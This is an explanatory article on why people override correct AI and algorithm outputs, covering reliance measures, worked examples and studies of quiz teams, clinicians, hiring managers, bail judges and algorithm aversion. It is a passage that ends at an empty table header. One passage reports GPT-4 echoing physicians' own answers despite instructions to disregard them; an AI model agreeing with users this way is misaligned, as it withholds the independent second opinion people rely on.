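# Why people override correct AI output, and whether model documentation can prevent it

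## What counts as a spurious override?

A spurious override occurs when a person rejects a correct AI output in favour of a wrong one. It can happen wherever an AI system recommends and a person decides, such as when a doctor reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, or a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default before signing. Organisations usually keep a person in that position to catch the AI's mistakes, and an override is warranted when it replaces a wrong output with a correct answer. But the authority to reject wrong outputs also allows the person to reject correct ones.

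One proposed remedy is to tell people beforehand where a model is strong and where it is weak, so that they question its output where it is likely to be wrong. Developers already publish some of this information in documents such as model cards, which are short, structured summaries of a model's intended uses, measured performance and limits. Researchers can test whether such a document changes what people override, but the result depends on how they count overrides, which is harder than it looks.

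### Four outcomes

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the four possible outcomes of a yes/no decision.

| | Person accepts the output | Person overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | Right decision | Spurious override, wrong decision |
| AI wrong | Wrong decision | Warranted override, right decision |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output too often, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output too often. But frequency alone can mislead. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten decisions, and a person accepts seven of its recommendations and rejects three. By the totals, that person relies on the AI the right amount. If the three rejections land on the AI's three errors, all ten decisions come out right. If they land on correct recommendations, only four do. Schoeffer and colleagues use this case to distinguish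 how much people rely on an AI from how well they do so, and an override rate alone measures only the first.

The table works less well for tasks with more than two possible answers, because a person can reject a wrong output and replace it with a different wrong answer. Such an override is neither spurious nor warranted. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), point out that the common definition still scores it as appropriate because the person rejected bad advice.

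Language models are even harder to fit into this scheme. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a chatbot's answer can be partly correct, that its influence can build up over many turns with no single moment of acceptance, and that a question about someone's career has no answer key. A user may also adopt the model's argument but reject its conclusion. The paper suggests judging by results, so that a user under-relied on the model if they missed a goal without it that they would have reached by relying on it. This seems sensible, but it is hard to establish for any one person because it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. Most experiments avoid this difficulty by using tasks with one right answer per case, where the idea of a spurious override is clearest.

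### Trust, reliance and reliability

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways in which people and automation go wrong together. They used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often forget that when a condition is rare, most of the warnings from an alarm tuned to miss nothing will be false. An operator who ignores a warning after many false ones is disusing the alarm, perhaps with good reason. Disuse is therefore a looser idea than a spurious override, because it describes a pattern of neglect rather than a single event with a known right answer.

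*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) examines why people misuse or disuse automation. In one case of disuse, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

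Lee and See put trust at the centre of their explanation and distinguished it from reliance. Trust is the attitude of expecting the system to help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, which for an AI adviser means accepting or rejecting its output. Reliability is how often the system is right on a given kind of case. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, and a client may distrust a bank's adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best available.

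Trust calibration means matching trust, and the reliance that follows from it, to a system's reliability. Lee and See added two requirements that are important for documentation. Trust should rise and fall with the system's capability, which they called resolution, and it should apply to particular functions of the system, which they called specificity. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on common cases and 60% on rare ones, and a user expects 90% on both. The user's trust may be about right on average, but it is too low for the common cases, where a rejection is nearly always a mistake, and far too high for the rare ones.

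*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) notes that Lee and See subtitled their review "Designing for Appropriate Reliance" but never defined the phrase, working instead from examples of its absence. Later researchers interpreted it in two ways. Some took it to mean whatever behaviour gives the best joint performance, so that a person who is right half the time should always follow a machine that is right 99% of the time. Others judged each case separately and called reliance appropriate only when the person accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. The same override can be appropriate under one interpretation and inappropriate under the other.

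### The two standard measures

Schemmer and colleagues built their measures on a three-step procedure. The person judges the case alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. They set aside every case in which person and AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two ratios remain:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the AI's advice correct, the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
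- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first judgement was right and the AI's advice wrong, the share in which the person stays put.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1. The rate of spurious overrides among these disagreements is 1 minus relative AI reliance, and the rate of warranted overrides is relative self-reliance.

In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people each judge 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. This means participants kept their first answer in about 70% of disagreements when the AI was right and about 72% when it was wrong. That looks like a general habit of keeping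 first answers, although Schemmer and colleagues read the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group, which also saw the words that had influenced the classifier, kept their first answer in 61% and 69% of disagreements respectively. They may have been slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, though the change in AI reliance only just reached statistical significance.

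*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Ten used relative AI reliance, nine used relative self-reliance, and 20 had participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such independent first judgement, and that people may anchor on an answer they have just given. The procedure could therefore cause some of the stubbornness seen in these experiments.

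Simpler measures have worse problems. The rate at which people agree with an AI includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between studies.

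Even a combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to the advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no measurable gain in the cases where the advice was wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The researchers warn against treating the higher combined score as evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

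### A thousand cases

A simple example shows why spurious overrides deserve so much attention. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases and a person working alone is right on 700. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so knowing that one is wrong gives no hint about the other. Then both are right on 630 cases (0.9 × 0.7 × 1,000), only the AI is right on 270, only the person is right on 70, and both are wrong on 30. They disagree in 340 cases. If the person never abandons a shared answer, the number of correct final answers depends only on which answer the person chooses in those 340 cases.

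| What the person does in the 340 disagreements | Spurious overrides | Warranted overrides | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides half at random | 135 | 35 | 800 |
| Always overrides | 270 | 70 | 700 |
| Overrides only when the AI is wrong | 0 | 70 | 970 |

Overriding the AI only in the disagreements where the person is right would add 70 correct answers to the AI's own total. Deciding each disagreement by coin toss would lose 100. The person's doubt carries some information, since the AI is wrong in 10% of all cases and 21% of disagreements, but it is still right in 79% of disagreements.

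If the person overrides a share *w* of the 70 wrong outputs and a share *s* of the 270 correct ones, the number of correct decisions is 900 + 70*w* − 270*s*. Overriding improves accuracy only if 70*w* is larger than 270*s*, which means *w* must be more than about 3.9 times *s*. Someone who catches 40% of the wrong outputs in these disagreements can therefore reject at most about 10% of the correct ones before overriding lowers accuracy. With independent errors, this threshold is the AI's odds of being right (9 to 1) divided by the person's (7 to 3), so it rises steeply as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same person would need *w* to be about 42 times *s*.

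Participants in the hotel-review experiment had a ratio far below 3.9, at about 1.02 without explanations. At those rates, the person in the example would make roughly 760 correct decisions, 140 fewer than by always following the AI. The comparison is only illustrative, because people might well behave differently with an AI that was right nine times in ten.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if a person is equally likely to override a correct recommendation and a wrong one, and the AI does better than chance, the expected accuracy of the final decisions cannot exceed the AI's own.

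The coin-tosser in the example relies on the AI too little and also picks the wrong cases to override. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure these two faults separately. It defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, which is 50% for the coin-tosser and 79% (270 of 340) for the perfect discriminator. Someone who stayed at 50% but chose the cases perfectly would accept 170 correct outputs and override all 70 wrong ones, but would also have to override 100 correct ones, for a total of 870 correct decisions. The coin-tosser therefore makes 170 fewer correct decisions than the perfect discriminator, 100 from relying too little and 70 from picking the wrong cases. The paper suggests that someone who misjudges how often the AI is right may need its accuracy figures,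 which documentation could supply. Someone who knows the figures and still picks badly needs something else, such as a better display or a stronger reason to think the case through.

### Wrong in the event, or unreasonable from the start

The perfect discriminator always knows which of the two is right, but real people rarely have enough information to do this. If nothing in a case distinguishes the AI's errors from its successes, the best anyone can do in the example is follow the AI every time and accept 100 mistakes. A person who does so has made no error of judgement, even though scoring case by case would count 70 failures to override.

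Fok and Weld call that kind of score outcome-graded and argue against it with an example of two identical loan applications. The AI makes the same prediction for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no one could have told the applications apart. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which a person should accept the AI's answer when, given what is known at the time, it can be expected to be better than their own.

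Under that standard, an override can turn out wrong and still have been reasonable. Fok and Weld mention photographers who switch off automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to get the exposure wrong there. On a day when the camera would have got it right, the override is spurious but still reasonable. Private information, something relevant that the person knows and the AI was not given, can justify an override in the same way. An override can also turn out right even though the person was following an unreasonable policy. Someone who overrides the AI in all 340 disagreements makes 70 warranted overrides, any of which would look like vigilance in an incident report, but also discards 200 correct decisions.

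In the hotel-review experiment, participants rarely switched to the AI's answer, which Schemmer and colleagues saw as a "severe share of under-reliance". But participants who were shown no explanations were right on 55.5% of the reviews by themselves, while the AI was right on 50% of the ones they saw. When the two disagreed, the participants were right more often, so favouring their own judgement was the better policy. They could hardly have known this, since the researchers had given them no accuracy figures. If the AI had been far more accurate than they were, and they had known it, the same refusals would have been hard to defend. Documentation can therefore change which overrides are reasonable, even if it doesn't change what people do.

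### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

To identify a spurious override, a researcher has to know the AI's output, the right answer and the person's final choice. To call the override unreasonable, the researcher must also know what information the person had. A trust questionnaire records none of this. Participants usually fill it in at the end of the session, and it covers the system as a whole. In one study, Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. The group that saw explanations followed correct advice more often than the other group, 38.9% of the time against 29.6%. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have missed this difference, because the groups' average trust scores were nearly the same, at 4.40 and 4.45.

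In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. But that leaves about 82% of the variation in following unexplained, and following a recommendation is good only when the recommendation is right.

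## How often are correct AI answers overridden, and when is overriding justified?

In studies, people rejected correct AI output at rates from under 4% to about 70%. Much of this range comes from differences in what each study counted, so the percentages mean little without their denominators.

### Quiz teams with AI partners

The lowest override rate comes from a quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI partners from a pool of systems running on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and a short explanation, and then chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.6% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.4% of the time. Picking one of the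 two AIs at random would have given 59.2%.

The teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer on 3.7% of the questions where their first answer was wrong and the correct one appeared somewhere in at least one AI's output, explanations included. They gave up a correct answer of their own on 1.5% of the questions where they were right at first and at least one AI was wrong. The denominator for the 1.5% comes from the formal definition in the paper's appendix, while the main text loosely describes the figure as a share of all the questions that teams first got right.

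The 3.7% is low for two reasons. In about half of all cases, the team had no first answer or little confidence in it, so it had little reason to override an AI and took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The measure also counts a failure only when the team kept its first answer, so it misses teams that swapped one wrong answer for another. That was a real risk with two AI partners, because a team that didn't know the answer and had to work out which AI was right chose wrongly about one time in six.

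The failure rate rose to 60.7% when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the correct one. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which may be part of the explanation. But the figure covers only cases where the shared answer was wrong. If a team and an AI reach the same answer separately, that answer is often more likely to be right than the other AI's, and a team that sensibly went with the majority would appear biased in these cases. Showing a bias would also require looking at cases where the shared answer was right. The AIs' confidence scores offered little help, since teams that used them to choose between answers were right 52.3% of the time.

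An earlier version of *AI, Take the Wheel* gives slightly different figures (3.9%, 1.7% and 64.5%) for the same 24 matches, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

On the tournament's other questions, any player or AI could buzz in with an answer, and a team could also override an AI partner more bluntly by muting it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and those eight captured 79% of the gain available to a team with perfect foresight. Most mutings came too late, but 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a 20-question game. The ninth team, a strong one, muted its AIs so readily that it lost points they would have won.

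### Clinicians and written cases

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses found a higher rate in a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (October 2026). They recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel and gave each 21 short fictional cases. Each case came with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and then learned whether it had been correct.

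Participants rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16.5%) and accepted 374 of 748 wrong ones (50%). Half the participants had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, 26 of them for correct recommendations. Excluding those 26 lowers the rejection rate for correct recommendations to 13.2% (86 of 654).

This rate measures something different from the quiz teams' 3.7%. The clinicians gave no initial answer, so the denominator includes every correct recommendation, even those that matched what the clinician already thought. They also didn't have to say what they would do instead, so a nurse who rejected a sound recommendation might have chosen an equally sound alternative, which would not be a spurious override.

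| Study | Correct output rejected | Share of | Wrong output accepted | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, hotel reviews without explanations | 70.4% | Reviews the person first got wrong and the AI got right | 28.1% | Reviews the person first got right and the AI got wrong |
| Gor and colleagues, quiz questions | 3.7% | Questions the team first got wrong, with the correct answer in an AI's output | 1.5% | Questions the team first got right, with at least one AI wrong |
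| Choudhury and colleagues, clinical cases | 16.5% | All correct recommendations | 50.0% | All wrong recommendations |

The participants in these studies also differed in how well they could do the task without AI. Those in the hotel-review experiment had an opinion on every review and were, on average, slightly more accurate than the AI on the ones they saw. The quiz players often had no answer, and their AI partners usually outperformed them.

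The AI was right on fewer than half of the clinicians' cases, and they learned this as they worked. Some extra suspicion was reasonable, and it improved their results. They accepted a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one in 942 of 1,428 decisions (66%), whereas accepting everything would have been right 48% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same two rejection rates would produce about 80% right decisions, ten points worse than accepting everything. At those rates, clinicians do better than accepting everything only if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time. They would probably reject less from a better system, but whether their overrides would still help depends on how much less.

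Specialists may behave differently from this mostly nursing sample. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but did not rely on the AI much overall.

A randomised trial with physicians shows another difficulty in measuring overrides. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) assigned 70 physicians to one of two ways of working with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, gave the AI their answers along with the case, and could then revise them. The first group averaged 85% and the second 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not a statistically significant lead over the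 physicians who used it. In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians using an ordinary version of the model did significantly worse than the model alone.

Everett and colleagues report changes in scores but no override rate. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. An unchanged score doesn't necessarily mean the physician ignored the AI, because physicians already had full marks in 61 cases and could not improve. GPT-4 also often repeated what physicians had told it, and when it repeated a mistake, they had nothing to override. In a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's own 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did.

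### What discretion costs employers and courts

Participants in these experiments could lose points or look foolish. Two field studies estimate the harm from overrides in practice, although neither has data showing whether each override was right or wrong.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for similar low-skilled service jobs. Applicants took an online test, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

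At locations with an average exception rate, introducing the test lengthened workers' time in the job by roughly a quarter. Where the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the gain was under a tenth. Among the 445 managers who had the ratings, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Turnover was expensive because the median worker in these jobs stayed only 99 days and each new hire spent some weeks in paid training.

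Managers who hired red applicants over higher-rated ones do not appear to have seen strengths that the test missed. Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over in one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired first was only 4%, which could be noise. In the firms that recorded output, managers who made more exceptions also did not appear to find more productive workers.

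The study may overcount overrides because it has no record of job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down appears to have ignored the test. Managers also chose how much discretion to use and were not randomly assigned. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location with similar applicants, but the result is still a correlation.

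Bail decisions are harder to judge because when a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) works around this problem using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

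The method works because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Their cases show roughly how all such defendants would behave if released, including those whom stricter judges detained. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from these patterns to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They made a separate estimate for each judge, with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants as the judge did.

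Matching the release rates matters because a judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky may still override it if she thinks the court should detain fewer people. An accuracy figure can't settle that policy disagreement. When the release rates match, the comparison measures the judge's skill in picking whom to release.

By this measure, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues estimated these shares for the group as a whole because the figures for most individual judges were too imprecise to classify them as better or worse than the algorithm.

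### Two people with the same override rate

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar points on the risk scale, and for defendants who had similar records. A court administrator who saw only override rates could not have told the two groups apart.

In the thousand-case example from the previous section, the AI was wrong in 70 of its 340 disagreements with the person. Suppose two people each override it 70 times, an override rate of 7%. If one of them overrides exactly the 70 errors, 970 final decisions are correct, 70 more than the AI would get right alone. If the other overrides 70 disagreements at random, about 14 of those overrides will be warranted and 56 spurious, leaving about 858 correct decisions, about 42 fewer than the AI alone.

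People may override an AI often even if they don't distrust it. They may know something the AI doesn't, want a different outcome, or trust the AI but trust themselves more. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and Moehring (2025), overconfidence explained more of people's under-use of AI predictions than doubt about the AI did.

### Knowing something the AI was not told

The usual argument for letting people override an AI is that they may have information the AI lacks. A shopkeeper may know that the road outside will be closed next week, or a doctor may have seen a patient wince. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) notes that most firms that use data-driven tools let managers override them for this reason.

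Angelova and colleagues use the term more broadly, for anything available to a judge but not to the algorithm, whether or not it predicts anything. For example, a defendant's file may contain a pretrial officer's note about a threat to a witness, which is relevant to the risk but which the algorithm doesn't use. The judge may also be in a bad mood because the local football team lost, which is also unavailable to the algorithm but has nothing to do with the defendant. Either can lead the judge to override the algorithm, and the judge may feel equally sure in both cases.

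To see which kind was involved, the researchers built a second algorithm that imitated each group's release decisions using only the information the original algorithm had, leaving out the judges' private information. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm that imitated them, so their private information seems to have helped, while the unskilled judges did worse than the one that imitated them.

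A survey of the judges suggests what these additions were: when deciding whether to set money bail, the skilled judges gave far more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the unskilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the unskilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct. They also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

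Evidence from medicine is just as mixed, although it mostly concerns written guidelines. Angelova and colleagues review one study which found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation had no measurable justification. Another study they review found that physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more. Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation, since they are choosing for themselves and their families.

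### Screeners who caught a faulty score

The best evidence that workers can tell an algorithm's bad outputs from its good ones comes from a child-welfare hotline. Call screeners there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so it showed screeners some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

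The screeners overrode faulty scores more often than sound ones, which is a much better sign than a low override rate would have been. If they had simply distrusted the algorithm, they would have rejected both equally often. Full automation would have accepted the faulty scores.

In the study, however, a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated from correct inputs. This tests whether people notice a malfunction, but not whether they can spot the mistakes a model makes when it is working normally, and it doesn't establish that each override was better for the child. Screeners had the details of the call and the family's records, so a score based on faulty data may have looked out of place. The bail judges had a harder job, because their algorithm was working as designed and its errors did not stand out in this way.

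So the two findings are compatible. An override is more likely to be right when the person can point to something specific, such as a missing fact or a plainly wrong input. A general feeling that the score is too high is a much weaker reason, especially when the person has the same facts as the algorithm and the algorithm has the better record with them.

### Giving the advice the same weight every time

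Even people with useful private information can waste it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe a habit they call naïve advice weighting. People form their own prediction, look at the algorithm's, and settle on a weighted average of the two. They use about the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

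Suppose a bakery's algorithm forecasts sales of 100 loaves a day. On an ordinary day, the algorithm is right, but the baker guesses 80, splits the difference and makes 90, which is ten too few. On another day there is a street festival that the algorithm has no data on. The baker correctly guesses 180, but she splits the difference again and makes 140, which is 40 too few. By splitting the difference both times, she changed the forecast when she had no extra information and didn't change it enough when she did.

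If the baker puts weight *k* on the algorithm and 1 − *k* on her own guess, she is off by 20(1 − *k*) loaves on the ordinary day and 80*k* on the festival day. No value of *k* makes both errors zero. Trusting the algorithm more would reduce the ordinary-day error but increase the festival error, and trusting it less would do the opposite, so a campaign to change her average level of trust wouldn't solve the problem.

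In yes/no decisions, a close equivalent is to reject advice at a fixed rate regardless of the case. Participants in the hotel-review experiment came close to doing this, but they had almost no private information, so the cause may have been different.

### Telling people what the algorithm already knows

To use private information well, people have to know that the algorithm doesn't have it. If the bakery's algorithm has already included the festival in its forecast of 180 loaves, a baker who doesn't realise this may add another 80 and end up with 260. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tried telling people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them. This helped people judge when to depart from the algorithm, and their predictions improved.

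A list of the model's inputs is about the simplest thing that documentation could offer. It is short, and a developer can publish it without revealing how the model works. Readers can then check in each case whether they know anything that isn't on the list. An overall accuracy figure can help people decide how much to rely on the algorithm in general, but it doesn't help them identify cases like the festival day.

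*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't have, rather than asking them for a forecast of their own. The baker would answer zero on the ordinary day and 80 on the day of the festival. The paper proves, in simplified models, that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. The adjustment contains only the baker's errors about the festival, whereas a full forecast would also include her errors about weekday demand, prices and everything else the algorithm already handles.

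The bail study is a reason not to expect too much from disclosure alone. Each judge's pretrial report listed every risk factor the algorithm used, and the judges had been trained on how the scoring worked, yet about 90% of them still did worse than the algorithm. The study had no comparison group of judges without the list, so the list may have helped somewhat. But a judge can know that the algorithm hasn't considered a fact without knowing whether the fact matters. The judges who put weight on race, for example, were using information the algorithm didn't have, but they should not have used it.

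Someone using a chatbot can type in a missing fact and ask again. These judges could not, because the risk score had a fixed set of inputs, so a judge who knew something extra could only follow the recommendation or override it. But in the GPT-4 trial, the model sometimes leaned towards the physician's own answers even when instructed to disregard them. A physician who types in a suspected diagnosis along with the new fact may therefore get agreement instead of the second opinion she needed.

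## Why does a visible mistake cost an AI so much trust?

People sometimes override correct AI answers because they saw the AI make a mistake earlier. Losing some trust is reasonable, since an error is evidence about reliability. It becomes a problem when people lose more trust than the error warrants, or hold an AI to a standard they would not apply to a colleague.

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a better algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses the term more loosely, counting any failure to follow correct advice. It reports a rate of 45.1% for the general public and 44.4% for people at the US Military Academy at West Point. But as the paper acknowledges, someone who keeps a first answer may simply be confident in it. To find out whether mistakes cause the aversion,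 researchers have to control who sees the algorithm make them.

### Betting on a forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 people. In Study 1, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each of a series of real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each student had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made forecasts.

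The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups for a practice phase covering 15 students. One group made forecasts and saw how they turned out. Another saw the model's forecasts and how those turned out. A third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then moved on to ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten students.

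Participants chose a forecaster before seeing any of the cases, so they were not overriding a single answer. They also had no private information that could justify choosing themselves over the model. In every group in every study, people would have done better on average by choosing the model.

In Study 2, everyone saw both forecasters, and the way the bonus worked varied. In Studies 3a and 3b, the task changed to ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers, and the model made about half as much error as people did. Study 3b repeated 3a with a larger sample because Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in similar studies beforehand. In Study 4, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

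| Study | Participants | Alternative to the model | Average error, model | Average error, human | Drop in share choosing the model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, students | 361 | Oneself | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 41 points |
| 2, students | 206 | Oneself | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles | No comparison group |
| 3a, airline passengers | 410 | Oneself | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | 13 points |
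| 3b, airline passengers | 1,036 | Oneself | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 16 points |
| 4, students | 354 | A stranger | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 24 points |

The last column compares people who saw both forecasters during practice with people who never saw the model perform. Each figure is the largest drop consistent with the paper's significance tests, and the real drop was probably close to it. The drop was smaller in the airline studies, where the model's lead was much wider, but those studies also recruited online workers instead of people visiting a university laboratory.

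By contrast, seeing the human forecaster make mistakes did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the human, even though the human's mistakes were larger.

### Why a better record did not help

Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters in practice, 610 saw the model do better. Even those 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but not in Study 3a.

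The participants' confidence ratings suggest why. In Study 1, the control group rated its confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and its confidence in itself at 2.70. Among people who had seen both perform, the ratings were 2.63 for the model and 2.66 for themselves. Confidence in the model had fallen to about the level of people's confidence in themselves, which had hardly changed. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

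Some of the loss of confidence was justified, because the model forecast students' success better than people did but still not well. In Study 1 its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which implies that it came within five percentiles of the correct answer about 18% of the time. The control group expected 47%. People who had seen both the model and a human make forecasts expected 37%, which was closer but still about twice the actual rate. Expectations were even further off in the airline task. The control group in Study 3b expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right.

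The same people were just as unrealistic about their own forecasts, and practice did less to correct this. Those who had seen both forecasters in Study 1 thought their own forecasts would come within five percentiles 32% of the time, when the real figure for participants was about 14%. They expected the model to do so 37% of the time, so it was still the better choice by their own estimates. Overconfidence may partly explain why people bet on themselves anyway, but the aversion also appeared in Study 4, where the human forecaster was a stranger.

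Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people expect a model to be better on average but think only a human can be exactly right. Participants in every group thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. In Study 3b, even among people who believed this about the model, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti that revives a weaker version of the idea, in which people accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. That might explain why some people prefer human forecasters in general, but it is harder to see why watching a model perform would strengthen the preference.

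A more promising explanation is that people expect humans to learn. Participants rated the human forecaster better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. If a person will correct an error and a machine will repeat it forever, the error is a stronger reason to stop relying on the machine. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) build on this idea, proposing that an algorithm's mistakes can increase trust if people think it can learn from them. In the admissions task, however, the humans barely improved. Participants in Study 2 got feedback after every practice forecast, but their average error was 29.1 percentiles in practice and 28.6 afterwards.

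### Confident mistakes

A wrong answer from an AI damages trust more when it comes with a high confidence score. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), using a betting game of 60 questions about invented facts, which nobody could look up. For each question, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on their judgement. They then learned whether the AI had been right.

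The researchers simulated the AI, which gave them full control over its errors. On ordinary questions it was right 70% of the time. Its confidence score was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so someone who accepted every answer scored above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged the AI correctly about 91% of the time.

One group saw only ordinary questions. Another saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. The five confident errors reduced this group's bets for the rest of the game.

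| | Average bet up to question 40 | Correct judgements | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements |
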